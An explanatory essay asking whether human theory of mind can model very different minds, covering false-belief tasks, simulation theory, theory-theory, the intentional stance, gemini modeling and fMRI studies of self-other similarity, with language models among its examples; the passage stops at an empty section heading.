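# Can human theory of mind model minds built very differently from ours?

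## What does it mean to model a mind, and how can minds differ?

Mentalising means attributing beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions to someone to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists and philosophers also call it theory of mind or mindreading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses these names for essentially one capacity. In its example, Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the local grocery store. Anyone who attributes that desire and belief to him can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there.

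Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" when they asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the attributions yield predictions about behaviour. They deliberately set aside whether the attributions are right. By their definition, a child who is wrong about the motives of everyone around her still has a theory of mind. People readily attribute intentions even to cars and thunderstorms, so whether they can model minds very unlike their own is mostly a question of whether their attributions are accurate.

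Researchers disagree about how people attribute mental states to others. According to simulation theory, people run their own mental processes on imagined inputs. According to theory-theory, they apply a body of knowledge about minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that they ask what it would be rational for the other to do, which he called taking the intentional stance.

### The false-belief task

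A correct prediction is poor evidence of mentalising. Otterski observes in *Mindreading* that someone who sees a hand move towards a cup can predict that the hand will pick it up just from having seen a lot of hands and cups. Bloom and German (2000) give a similar case in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If I know that the chocolate is in the basket and I see you hunting for food, I may expect you to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering your beliefs. Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff's paper saw that the remedy is to use a situation where the other's belief is false, so that the facts and the belief lead to different predictions.

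Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it into what is now the standard version. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Two other questions (where is it really, and where was it first?) check that the child has followed the story. Children usually start to answer "in the basket" between four and five, while younger children tend to choose the box.

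A child who passes knows that the marble is in the box but still predicts that Sally will look in the basket, so the prediction cannot come straight from the child's own knowledge of where the marble is. It has to depend on some fact about Sally. The child may be tracking her belief, or may be using something cruder, such as a rule that people who did not see a change will get the answer wrong. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* reports a later experiment on this question. Some developmental psychologists report that four- and five-year-olds, the age group that passes, make systematic mistakes when the character's belief is true, although a child with a firm grasp of belief should find that version easy.

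Failing the false-belief task shows less than passing it. Bloom and German point out that the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail comparable tasks that don't involve beliefs, such as saying what a photograph shows after the scene it captured has changed. Yet even younger children keep track of what others know. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and gestured towards it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

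Tests for older children and adults exist, but their results do not agree. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* gathers 27 samples of people who took two popular tests, Strange Stories (explaining why a character in a short story said something) and Reading the Mind in the Eyes (judging a mental state from a photograph of the eyes). The average correlation between the scores was 0.089, which is close to zero. If both tests measured a single ability, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the other. A claim that someone is "good at theory of mind" therefore needs to name the test.

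Another gap in the Sally-Anne task, which matters more for unfamiliar minds, is that the child learns nothing about what Sally is like. In *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) distinguish a mind, meaning a person's complete set of cognitive systems, from the mental states it produces. If Sally is deeply suspicious and expects Anne to steal from her, she may well check the box first, so the answer that counts as a failure on the standard task becomes the better prediction. Conway and colleagues propose that people place each mind they meet in a "Mind-space" whose dimensions are the ways in which minds vary, such as suspiciousness, intelligence and memory. People then estimate how probable a mental state is, given both the situation and that mind's position in the space. An observer hardly needs to know the personality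 of someone being chased by a bear, but in other situations the prediction depends mainly on what kind of mind the person has.

### Four ways in which another mind can differ

Sally's return to the room is a convenient place to sort these differences, because her behaviour can change for quite separate reasons.

Another mind may differ from ours only in what it believes and wants. In the standard task, Sally thinks an object is in the basket, while the child knows it is in the box. Similarly, a dog may wait at the front door for an owner who has come in through the garden. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, can also lack information about events after its training data ended. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 had training data only through 2024 and, in an early test, no internet connection. Its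 replies disputed that the year was 2025 and accused the tester, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, of trickery. With access to current information, it gave the right date. An observer can model all of these minds by asking what each has had a chance to find out.

Minds also differ in their settings: how cautious, patient or trusting they are. The suspicious Sally has the same information as the ordinary one but acts on it differently. When two puppies from one litter see the same stranger, one may walk up to him while the other stays under the table. LLMs differ in their tolerance of risk, for example. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a portfolio task and found all of them risk-averse, though to different degrees. They could also give a model a chosen risk attitude by fine-tuning it (training it further).

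It is less clear whether an LLM's attitude to risk stays the same from one occasion to the next. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes stable "risk personalities" based on three tasks, including steering a drone through uncertain wind and managing investments. The models Buchanan and Foster tested avoided options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences shifted with the wording of the prompt, and how much they preferred one option to another could depend on what other options were available. People are inconsistent about risk too, but one cautious choice is still weak evidence that an LLM is cautious in general.

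Minds differ more when their senses, bodies or feelings differ. If a dog took Sally's place and a sausage replaced the marble, the dog would probably go to the box, since it can smell the sausage there. A driver who cannot tell red from green stops at a traffic light because the top lamp is lit.

In Premack and Woodruff's own experiment, the predictor's body may have caused some of its errors. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas, then let her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the same problem, in which a box loaded with cement blocks stood in the way and the solution was to take the blocks out. Premack and Woodruff suggest that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee is unlikely to see why anyone would unload the box before moving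 it. This is a conjecture about one animal and three trials, and Sarah got the next three right. But it is easy to imagine people making the reverse mistake and expecting Sarah to unload a box she could move as it was.

An LLM that works only with text has no eyes or ears, and it does not receive words as a human reader does. Models in the OLMo2 family, for example, receive the year 2002 as two fragments, "200" and "2" (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*). Whether any such system feels anything is an open question, but it has no stomach, so hunger cannot explain its behavior.

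The remaining difference is in basic organisation, meaning how memory, drives, learning and decision-making fit together, and whether there is only one of the creature. Architecture refers to this organisation and the senses, as distinct from what a mind currently believes or wants. A person with severe amnesia might return to the room with no idea that there had ever been a marble. An octopus has more than half of its neurons in its arms, which makes it harder to say what the octopus as a whole knows, as opposed to what one arm is doing. An operator can copy an LLM and run the copies in parallel. If Sally were one of two copies and the other stayed in the room with Anne, where Sally looked when she returned would depend on whether the copies shared their records, an issue that doesn't arise for a human Sally.

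Van Adrichem and colleagues found a less exotic oddity of organisation. They measured which year an LLM treats as the present in two ways. They asked it directly, and they gave it the words "In [year] there" for successive years to see where its preferred next word switched from "was" to "is" or "will". After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, both measures gave a year within one year of the end of the training data, as they would if the model had a single belief about the date. When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, however, the direct answer followed in 94.6% of cases and the verb tense in only 1.7%. If a person became convinced that it was 2031, we would expect her verb tenses to change too. These were mostly small, openly available models, and the largest current ones may behave differently. Even so, the finding is a reason for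 caution about the first of these four categories, because what looks like an ordinary false belief can turn out to be two loosely connected things.

The categories have no sharp borders. Memory is one of the dimensions in Conway and colleagues' Mind-space, and their forgetful character Walter, who may not remember leaving his chocolate in the cupboard, differs only by degree from someone with amnesia. Their framework treats an unusual mind as one far along a familiar scale. Being one of several copies, however, doesn't fall on any scale that people have needed to understand one another.

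### Three kinds of success

Suppose a passenger predicts that a colour-blind driver will stop "because he can see that the light is red". The driver does stop, but because he noticed which lamp was lit. The passenger predicted the behaviour correctly but got the mental state wrong, and does not know how the lights look to the driver. Predicting what someone will do, attributing the right mental states to them, and knowing what their experience is like are separate achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction for machines, between predicting behaviour and genuinely attributing mental states.

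Claims about behaviour can be checked by watching what someone does, but claims about mental states are harder to check. Most tests avoid the problem by using fictional characters. Sally is a doll and has no beliefs, so the "correct" answer is only the one that most adults give or that the test's designers reasoned out. For *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) instead filmed eight volunteers in mock job interviews. Halfway through and at the end, the volunteers privately reported what they were thinking, such as how well they were performing or what the other person thought of them. Fifty-five participants then watched the recordings and estimated those answers, along with each volunteer's personality and IQ. Those who judged the traits more accurately also judged the mental states more accurately, as Conway and colleagues' account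 predicts.

The method depends on targets honestly reporting what is on their minds, which animals cannot do. LLMs readily produce such reports, but they have learned from human text how these reports usually sound, so a match between an observer's guess and the model's report is weaker evidence that the guess is right than it would be with a job candidate.

There is no accepted way to check whether we have understood another mind's experience. A doctor who has never had a migraine may predict that a patient will close the curtains, and may be right that the patient has a severe headache and wants darkness, but still not know what the migraine is like. The doctor can at least hope that their own headaches give them some idea of it. It is hard to say what could give a human a similar starting point for understanding an octopus's experience.

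Long and colleagues recruited volunteers from Oxford and from a community centre in Tewkesbury, and measured how they differed in six personality traits and IQ. Much of the experimental evidence on "dissimilar" minds likewise concerns people with different opinions, tastes or temperaments, meaning that their beliefs, wants or settings differ. A participant who has never met the candidate on the screen can still assume a lot about him, such as that he hears the questions, remembers the last one, and doesn't want to look foolish. The bear example works for the same reason. Fear is a safe guess because anyone a bear can chase has a body and can be killed. If someone threatens to delete one of a thousand running copies of a program, the situation no longer settles what state, if any, to attribute.

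Conway and colleagues expect people to be poor at modeling minds from outside the population they grew up with, and they expect contact to help. The evidence they cite comes from human groups that differ in such things as culture or upbringing. Such results, encouraging or not, apply to an octopus or an LLM only if either people predict one another without relying on a shared architecture, or the unfamiliar mind happens to share the parts of the architecture on which the particular prediction depends.

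## Which ways of reading minds need the other mind to be similar?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols distinguished theory-theory from simulation theory by comparing them to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in a storm. An engineer can make a correct calculation from aerodynamic theory, or test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Only the second method needs something that resembles the aeroplane in the respects that matter. In simulation, the predictor's own mind is the model, so the accuracy of the prediction ought to depend on how closely the other mind resembles it.

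### Simulation

Frank is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it. His decision-making turns this desire and belief into a decision to go in. An observer who is at home and doesn't want a beer can imagine wanting one and standing where Frank stands, then let her own decision-making run on these pretend inputs. It produces a pretend decision to go in, which she attributes to Frank instead of acting on it (philosophers say the process is running "offline"). The philosopher Alvin Goldman, one of the first defenders of simulation theory, adds a step before the attribution, in which she looks inward and recognises what her mind has produced as a decision.

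Stich and Nichols (1997) say in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* that her pretend beliefs and desires must match Frank's, including how strong the desires are, and that her decision-making system must work like his. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes with the process, she should get the right answer even if she is quite ignorant of psychology and does not know how decisions work.

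An observer who simulates other minds can handle differences in belief and desire much more easily than differences in architecture. If Frank gave up drinking last month and she doesn't know, her inputs are wrong, but she can correct them once somebody tells her. If Frank's decisions came from a process unlike hers, correct inputs would not be enough to predict him.

Stich and Nichols also describe a kind of simulation that involves no pretence. A person can find out how a trick room looks through a peephole by looking, or what a psychoactive drug will do to a friend by taking it. This method needs no imagination, but it depends even more on the two individuals having similar bodies, so a person can't find out what chocolate does to a dog by eating some.

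Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is theory in disguise. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, how I imagine myself moving depends on how much physics I know, and Dennett asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Goldman replied that I resemble you in a way I don't resemble a bridge. I have to supply the workings of a bridge from what I know, but I already have the workings of a person and can let them run. Frank Jackson then argued that a simulator must at least assume that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's answer is that simulation can work because of a similarity the simulator has never thought about, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure and not because of any knowledge of chemistry.

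This seems right about people, but accepting it means granting Dennett's point about everything else. The less a creature resembles us, the more our "simulation" of it depends on what we happen to know. A simulator also doesn't have to check that the creature is similar to her, so nothing in the process shows her when it isn't.

The similarity can be limited to the part being simulated, however. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagines disconnecting her heart and feeding it pretend inputs. To predict how climbing three flights of stairs will affect someone else's heart, she runs her own and gets, perhaps, 120 beats per minute. As she notes, this is accurate only if the two hearts are relevantly similar, but their owners need not have anything else in common.

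Heal claims that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, and she doesn't think mindreading is much like the unhooked heart. To predict what you will conclude about bank rates, I have to think about bank rates. She is willing to grant that people have some general theory, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But to find out where your particular beliefs will lead, I have to entertain them myself and follow their implications.

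In later work, Heal limited simulation to cases where one thought makes sense of the next. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling Yama Sushi, I can think the matter through and predict that you will call. But to predict how a drug you have taken will affect you, I need to know what the drug does.

Predicting someone's conclusion by working through the same problem requires the other mind to think about things I can think about, and to get from one thought to another by steps I can follow. This is less than a general resemblance. Stich and Nichols give the example of one of them predicting the other's answer when he adds 123, 456 and 789. The obvious method is to do the sum, and it would work for any competent adder, with or without a human brain.

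### How much resemblance does copying need?

Simulation with the right inputs gives the right output more often when the predictor's mind works more like the target's. Typical people should therefore be better than unusual people at predicting others by simulation, because they resemble more of the people they have to predict. A simple calculation by the author, not based on experimental data, shows how quickly the benefit can disappear.

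Suppose many people each predict how hot a partner likes their curry. Everyone's preference is on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *r* is the correlation between the predictors' preferences and their partners'. If the predictors copy their own preference, the average squared error is 2(1 − *r*). If they always guess the average, it is 1. If they multiply their own preference by a weight *w*, it is 1 − 2*wr* + *w*². This error is smallest when *w* = *r*, where it is 1 − *r*².

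| Strategy | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy yourself | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Guess the average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use yourself with the best weight | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Predictors who copy their own taste do better than those who guess the average only when *r* is above 0.5. At 0.8, copying is nearly as good as the best weighting. At 0.2, its error is 60% larger than that of guessing the average. The predictors' taste still carries a little information at that level, which they can use by moving only a fifth of the way from the average towards their own taste.

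But nobody can find *r* by introspection. Predictors who assume a correlation of 0.8 when it is really 0.2 will use the wrong weight and get an error of 1.32, which is again worse than guessing the average. Guessing the average also requires knowing it. Most of us have met enough people to roughly estimate both the correlation and the average for curry, but we may not be able to estimate either for a new kind of animal or machine.

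The correlation also differs from one preference to another. Two people can agree about curry and disagree about money, and a dog is more like its owner in how much it likes sausages than in how much it likes the smell of other dogs.

Simulators can change the inputs rather than simply copy themselves, as the observer does when she imagines wanting a beer. But simulation theorists generally hold that people start from their own states and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. The adjustment takes effort because their own preferences keep intruding. If I am sure candidate A is the better choice, I may have to think about an acquaintance's clothes, diet and past remarks before I can imagine voting for candidate B.

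### Theory-theory

According to theory-theorists, people make the same predictions because they know, mostly without being able to state it, that someone who wants a certain outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, perform the action. If you want a copy of *The New York Times* and believe that a shop called News & Booze sells it, other people can predict that you will go there, and they don't have to want a newspaper, even in imagination, to do so.

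This method requires correct knowledge. A passenger with normal colour vision can learn that a colour-blind driver goes by the position of the lamp, and can then predict what he will do at ordinary traffic lights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that an artificial mind could likewise model people without empathy.

Where people get their theory of mind matters more for unfamiliar minds than for familiar ones. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children build it much as scientists build theories, by forming and revising hypotheses. Peter Carruthers and others think its core is innate. If Gopnik and Wellman are right, somebody who spends years with octopuses should be able to develop a decent theory of octopus minds. An innate theory would presumably fit human minds and might be hard to revise.

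Theory-theory also depends on resemblance more than it seems to. In 1997, Stich and Nichols imagined Nichols predicting who Stich would think had become president if Bill Clinton died. Besides a theory of how people draw inferences, Nichols needs to know whether Stich believes that Al Gore is the vice president and that vice presidents succeed presidents who die. They have never discussed either point. The obvious solution is for Nichols to assume that Stich shares his beliefs. Stich and Nichols say this is about the only serious proposal they know of for how someone predicting from a theory could fill in such details.

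Even someone with an excellent theory of inference may have to use her own background beliefs to fill in those of another mind. This is usually harmless when the other mind is a colleague's. We can easily remember that a dog has no views on the presidential succession, but it is much harder to list what an octopus takes for granted.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance requires less knowledge of how the other mind works. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to find out, and what it ought to want, given its interests. She then predicts that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. In a standard example, someone playing chess against a computer can treat it as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, and can expect it to take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its program.

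The intentional stance requires the target to be roughly rational relative to its goals, but not to resemble the predictor in any other way. This makes it attractive for predicting unfamiliar minds, since natural selection and engineering both tend to produce things that are fairly good at something.

To use the intentional stance, the predictor still needs to know what the target wants and be able to work out the rational way to get it. A beginner playing a grandmaster can predict that he will lose but can't predict the moves that will beat him. When the target acts irrationally, the rational action is the wrong prediction, and the stance offers little help in predicting the actual mistake. A person who shares the weakness may be able to imagine the mistake, and a psychologist who has studied it may know what to expect.

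### What people's mistakes show

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) uses such mistakes to work out which method people rely on. She mainly argues against the idea that people understand one another's minds by resonating with them. This idea was popular after the discovery of neurons that respond both to performing an action and to watching it.

Saxe argues that mistakes about minds show the same pattern as a common mistake about motion. Asked where an inner tube will go when it leaves the end of a spiral waterslide, many people draw a path that keeps curving. Someone who tested the question with a scale model might also make errors, but those would scatter around the right answer. The people who draw the curve all err in one direction because they are applying a false theory of motion.

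In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow ones. Both saw a bead go from the first dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When the experimenter asked what colour the adult thought it was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. They seem to have applied a rule that people who don't know something will get it wrong.

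Adults also use rules to predict what other people think. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. They would have been right if they had assumed that their spouse would answer as they did.

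However alike two minds are, simulating one with the other can go wrong if imagining a situation does not trigger the reactions that the situation itself would. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the endowment effect, people's usual tendency to demand more money for an object they own than others would give up to get it. Loewenstein and Adler let people examine a mug, imagine owning it and name the lowest price at which they would sell. Shortly afterwards, the researchers gave them a mug and offered to buy it back. The participants had systematically underestimated their own selling price. Predictor and target were the same person a few minutes apart, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the failure.

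Simulationists have replied that the inputs were wrong. They argue that people without a mug cannot properly imagine having one, because their actual situation limits their imagination. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* cites research by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein in support. Saxe accepts this kind of explanation for one common mistake, the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know. A simulator would make this mistake if she forgot to remove her own knowledge from the inputs.

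The children's answers about the beads are harder to explain this way. A child who forgot to adjust the inputs would say that the adult thinks the bead is green, and a child who adjusted them properly would say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe argues that simulationists have to explain why the inputs go wrong in the particular way that produces "red". *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds with simulationist explanations of children's errors in false-belief tests and of why adults are sometimes too generous and sometimes too cynical about other people's rationality.

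Heal instead suggests that pretend inputs set off only rational processes. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so on her view nobody should expect simulation to predict the owner's higher price. Stich and Nichols object that her notion of rationality is too elastic. They cite a story by Kahneman and Tversky in which two travellers arrive at the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second man. His extra distress is no more obviously rational than the mug owner's price, yet people predict it easily. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal can tell the two cases apart only by looking at which one people predict correctly.

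They propose keeping the idea that some mental processes respond to pretend inputs and others don't, and finding out which by experiment. I think this is the better version, but if nobody can say in advance which processes people can simulate in one another, there is little hope of predicting which parts of an unfamiliar mind they can simulate.

Saxe's examples make a good case that people use a theory at least some of the time, but not that they never simulate. In a later book, Nichols and Stich partly changed their minds about the argument. They noted that people are good at predicting one another's inferences and bad at predicting biased decisions, and concluded that where predictions are accurate there is a strong initial presumption in favour of simulation. Saxe disagrees, because a folk theory would also have to be right most of the time to be much use, so accuracy alone doesn't show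 which method people use.

The method affects which mistakes people make. Someone who simulates other minds should tend to assume they are like her own, while the mistakes of someone who uses a theory should reflect her beliefs about minds in general. Someone who thinks an octopus in a tank is lonely may be imagining herself in the tank, or may be applying a rule that animals need company. Telling her that octopuses are mostly solitary corrects the rule, but it may not stop her from imagining herself in the tank.

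### Hybrid accounts

Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, but disagree about how much each contributes. Goldman thinks simulation contributes more. A predictor might ask what she would do, then correct for known differences between herself and the other person. This is close to the weighted strategy in the curry example, where the predictors used their own taste but discounted it.

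Nichols and Stich give more weight to theory, with simulation helping in particular tasks. In one arrangement they sketched in 1997, the predictor simulates the target's reasoning to find out what he will come to believe, then uses a theory to work out what he will do. Saxe allows for another mixture, in which people use a theory to set up the simulation. The predictor has to decide which of her own beliefs to set aside before she runs the simulation, so she can't use the simulation to make that decision.

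On any of these accounts, the target has to resemble the predictor only where she simulates, and she can make up for some differences with knowledge. Some evidence suggests that this works even for feelings. People with Huntington's disease often have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, but they still know what disgust is and can attribute it to someone from other visual evidence. The philosopher Luca Barlassina takes this as support for a hybrid account. The finding suggests that an observer who lacks a feeling loses one way of detecting it but keeps another. However, these patients had presumably felt disgust for decades before they fell ill, and they lived among people who talked about it, so an observer who had never felt it would start with much less knowledge of it.

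### Gemini modeling

*Gemini modeling* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, as tsvibt, 2022) describes what has to be similar when one person understands another's thought. In its example, Alice usually eats Cheerios, but one morning she doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices green bananas on the counter and fetches a bowl, milk and a box of Cheerios. We can work out that she thought the Cheerios had run out, realised from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there was cereal after all.

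When we model Alice's belief that there are Cheerios in the cupboard, we have the same thought in our own minds. Our version of her thought is what tsvibt calls a gemini model. By contrast, when we predict where a tree will fall, we represent its weight and shape, but nothing in us plays the part that the weight plays in the tree.

Unlike ordinary simulation, this requires the two minds to match in how they use a particular thought. Alice may have worse eyesight than we do, or care less about breakfast, but her thought about the cupboard can still be nearly identical to ours if both minds do the same sort of thing with it, such as drawing conclusions from it and acting on it. He compares this to moving a human gene into a mouse embryo, which provides enough of the right surroundings for the gene to do much of what it does in a human, whereas a machine that merely copies DNA does not.

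A thought in an alien mind might not be connected to other thoughts as it would be in ours. We can say that a tree "believes" there is more water where its roots have already found some, but tsvibt doubts that anything in the tree is a twin of our thought about the water, because nothing in the tree draws conclusions from this as a person would. The language models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested may be a more realistic example. Stating a year in the prompt changed their direct answers but rarely their verb tenses, whereas a person's thought about what year it is affects both.

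Benson-Tilsen allows for a possible exception where norms constrain behaviour, such as in proof, law and negotiation. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without knowing how its author found it. A negotiator that wants a deal has to offer terms the other side prefers to walking away, however it arrives at them. Heal's rational steps and Dennett's intentional stance also work best in these cases, because when a standard of correctness settles what comes next, the predictor can consult the standard instead of the other mind. But a standard often allows many options. Most theorems have many valid proofs, and many different deals would satisfy both parties.

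A theory can let us predict how something will behave without reproducing it in ourselves. A forester can predict where a tree will fall without having anything like a tree inside her, and a doctor can predict what a drug will do to a patient without taking it. Such theories are also possible for parts of minds very different from ours, but they tend to be narrow.

Heal gives a reason to expect trouble with any broader theory. To predict particular decisions, it would have to specify which of someone's countless beliefs are relevant, and nobody has managed to state this in general, even for humans. We can predict other people because the same things usually seem relevant to them and to us. Our sense of relevance may mislead us about an alien mind, and a theory built from watching its behaviour is reliable only for situations like those we have watched. This doesn't rule out a good theory,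 but developing one as an alternative to consulting our own minds is a research programme that nobody has completed for any mind.

An observer can also predict a mind by experimenting on a second specimen of it. Heal mentions this option as a joke, saying that experimenting on one's own heart sounds risky and it might be better to carry a spare. The specimen has to resemble the target, but the observer does not have to resemble either of them. This may be the most accurate method available for predicting a program that its operator can copy. But if the copy turns down an offer, the operator learns only that the original will probably turn it down too, and still has to work out what either of them wanted.

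## Does the brain use the same regions for oneself and for others?

If people predict others by simulation, thinking about someone else should involve some of the same brain activity as thinking about themselves. The overlap should be greater for people they consider similar, since they have little reason to consult their own minds about someone they think is very different. From about 2005, psychologists tested both predictions with brain scanners.

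Most of these studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds. The scanner measures this change in small blocks of tissue called voxels, often about three millimetres across, so each voxel's signal combines the activity of a great many neurons. Researchers compare the signal during one task with the signal during another. A region that "responds to thoughts about oneself" is one where the signal was stronger during those thoughts than during the comparison task.

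Much of this research concerns the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), a region on the surfaces where the two frontal lobes face each other. By 2006, several studies had found activity in its lower (ventral) part when people reported their own personality, preferences or current feelings, while most studies of mentalising had found activity in its upper (dorsal) part. But the mentalising studies had mostly asked about historical figures, cartoon characters or moving shapes. Participants were unlikely to see these targets as similar to themselves, which might explain the dorsal activity.

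### A liberal and a conservative

Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006), in *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, tested this by introducing 15 students in the Boston area to two strangers. One was a liberal who did the things that students at north-eastern liberal arts colleges typically do. The other was a conservative, fundamentalist Christian who took part in religious and Republican events at a Midwestern university. In the scanner, participants judged how likely each stranger was to agree with 66 opinions and preferences, such as looking forward to going home for Thanksgiving or driving a small car purely for the environment. They also answered for themselves. The researchers had invented both strangers, so there were no true answers and the experiment could not measure how accurate the participants' judgments were.

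After the scan, the researchers used an Implicit Association Test to find out which stranger each participant identified with. Participants pressed one key for words like "me" and photographs of the liberal, and another for words like "they" and photographs of the conservative. In another round, "me" shared a key with the conservative. Someone who associates herself with the liberal should be faster in the first arrangement. The researchers ranked the participants by this difference in speed and divided them near the middle, counting eight as similar to the liberal and seven as similar to the conservative.

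In the ventral mPFC, the signal was higher for the similar stranger (0.18% above baseline) than for the dissimilar one (0.11% below it). The signal for the similar stranger was about the same as for oneself. In the dorsal mPFC, the signal was higher for the dissimilar stranger (0.82%) than for the similar one (0.57%). No other region responded more to the dissimilar stranger. The liberal was the similar stranger for some participants and the dissimilar one for others, so the result can't be due to something in the liberal's photograph or description.

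The more a participant associated herself with the liberal, the more her ventral mPFC responded to the liberal relative to the conservative (*r* = 0.54), and the less her dorsal mPFC did (*r* = −0.72). These correlations add less evidence than they appear to, because Mitchell and colleagues had found the two regions by searching the brain for places where the groups responded differently, and they had formed the groups from the same test scores. A region found this way will tend to correlate with the scores, and the search is more likely to pick out places where chance has exaggerated the effect. Even without this problem, 15 people give a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.54 running from about 0.04 to 0.82.

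The seven participants in the second group also barely identified with the conservative. On average, they responded only 13 milliseconds faster when "me" shared a key with the conservative, while the first group responded 120 milliseconds faster when it shared a key with the liberal. Only three of the 15 participants placed their own politics to the right of centre. So for much of the second group, the "similar" stranger was hardly more similar to them than the other one.

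Another analysis sorted the judgments, regardless of group, by whether the participant had given the same answer for the stranger as for herself. When the answers matched, the ventral mPFC responded almost exactly as it did when she judged herself. When they differed, it responded significantly less. The dorsal mPFC showed no significant difference. We would expect this if participants only sometimes used their own opinion as a guide. But a participant would also give matching answers if she reasoned that nearly all students, herself included, look forward to Thanksgiving. Participants also probably gave more matching answers for the similar stranger, in which case this analysis partly repeats the first one.

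Participants also liked the similar stranger better, and ventral activity correlated with a test of liking (*r* = 0.58) about as strongly as with the test of association with oneself. Mitchell and colleagues reply that dorsal activity tracked similarity but had no significant relation to liking (*r* = −0.28). That is a reasonable argument about the dorsal region, but the case for simulation depends on the ventral region, where liking and association with oneself explain the activity about equally well.

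### Do the same neurons respond?

*The Link between Social Cognition and Self-referential Thought* (Mitchell, Banaji and Macrae, 2005) reports an earlier experiment in which 18 people saw a series of faces during a brain scan. For some faces, they judged how pleased the person was to have the photograph taken, and for others, how symmetrical the face was. After the scan, they rated how similar each person was to themselves. Ventral mPFC activity rose with rated similarity for the faces whose feelings they had judged, but not for those whose symmetry they had judged. The dorsal mPFC showed only a marginal trend in the opposite direction.

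The contrast between the two tasks makes it less likely that the ventral activity was just a reaction to a likeable face, although someone checking a face for symmetry may not notice whether it is likeable. Participants rated similarity afterwards, so they may also have judged people as similar to themselves because those people's feelings seemed easy to read.

The peak of the ventral activity was on average about four voxels from the peaks in earlier studies of self-reflection, whereas the ventral and dorsal peaks were more than twelve voxels apart. This is close enough to suggest that the same region was active, but the neurons may have been different, because two tasks can raise the signal in one voxel by using different neighboring neurons.

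Jenkins, Macrae and Mitchell (2008), in *Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others*, tried to get around this limit by using the fact that neurons usually respond less to something when it is repeated soon afterwards. If one stimulus reduces the response to a different one, the two probably engage many of the same neurons. Bownds (2008), in *neuroimaging shows use of self thoughts*, gives the article's example that if the response to the number 3 is weaker after a 4 but not after a 40, many of the neurons that represent 3 probably also help to represent 4, but not 40.

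Jenkins and colleagues first located a ventral brain region that responded more when participants judged their own personality than when they judged another person's. In a separate task, participants reported their own preferences and opinions immediately after judging themselves, a person who shared their social and political attitudes, or a person with opposing attitudes. The region responded less to the self-report when participants had just judged themselves or the like-minded person, but not when they had just judged the person with opposing attitudes.

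This is better evidence than the 2006 correlations because the researchers chose the region with a separate task and then tested a prediction about it. It is still indirect, because a region can respond less when it receives weaker signals from elsewhere, even if its own neurons have not adapted. Half of the pairs also used the same question twice. A participant might decide that a like-minded person would enjoy European films, then report that she enjoys them herself. Some of the suppression may come from repeating an opinion rather than from using the same process to reach both answers.

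### Similarity or closeness?

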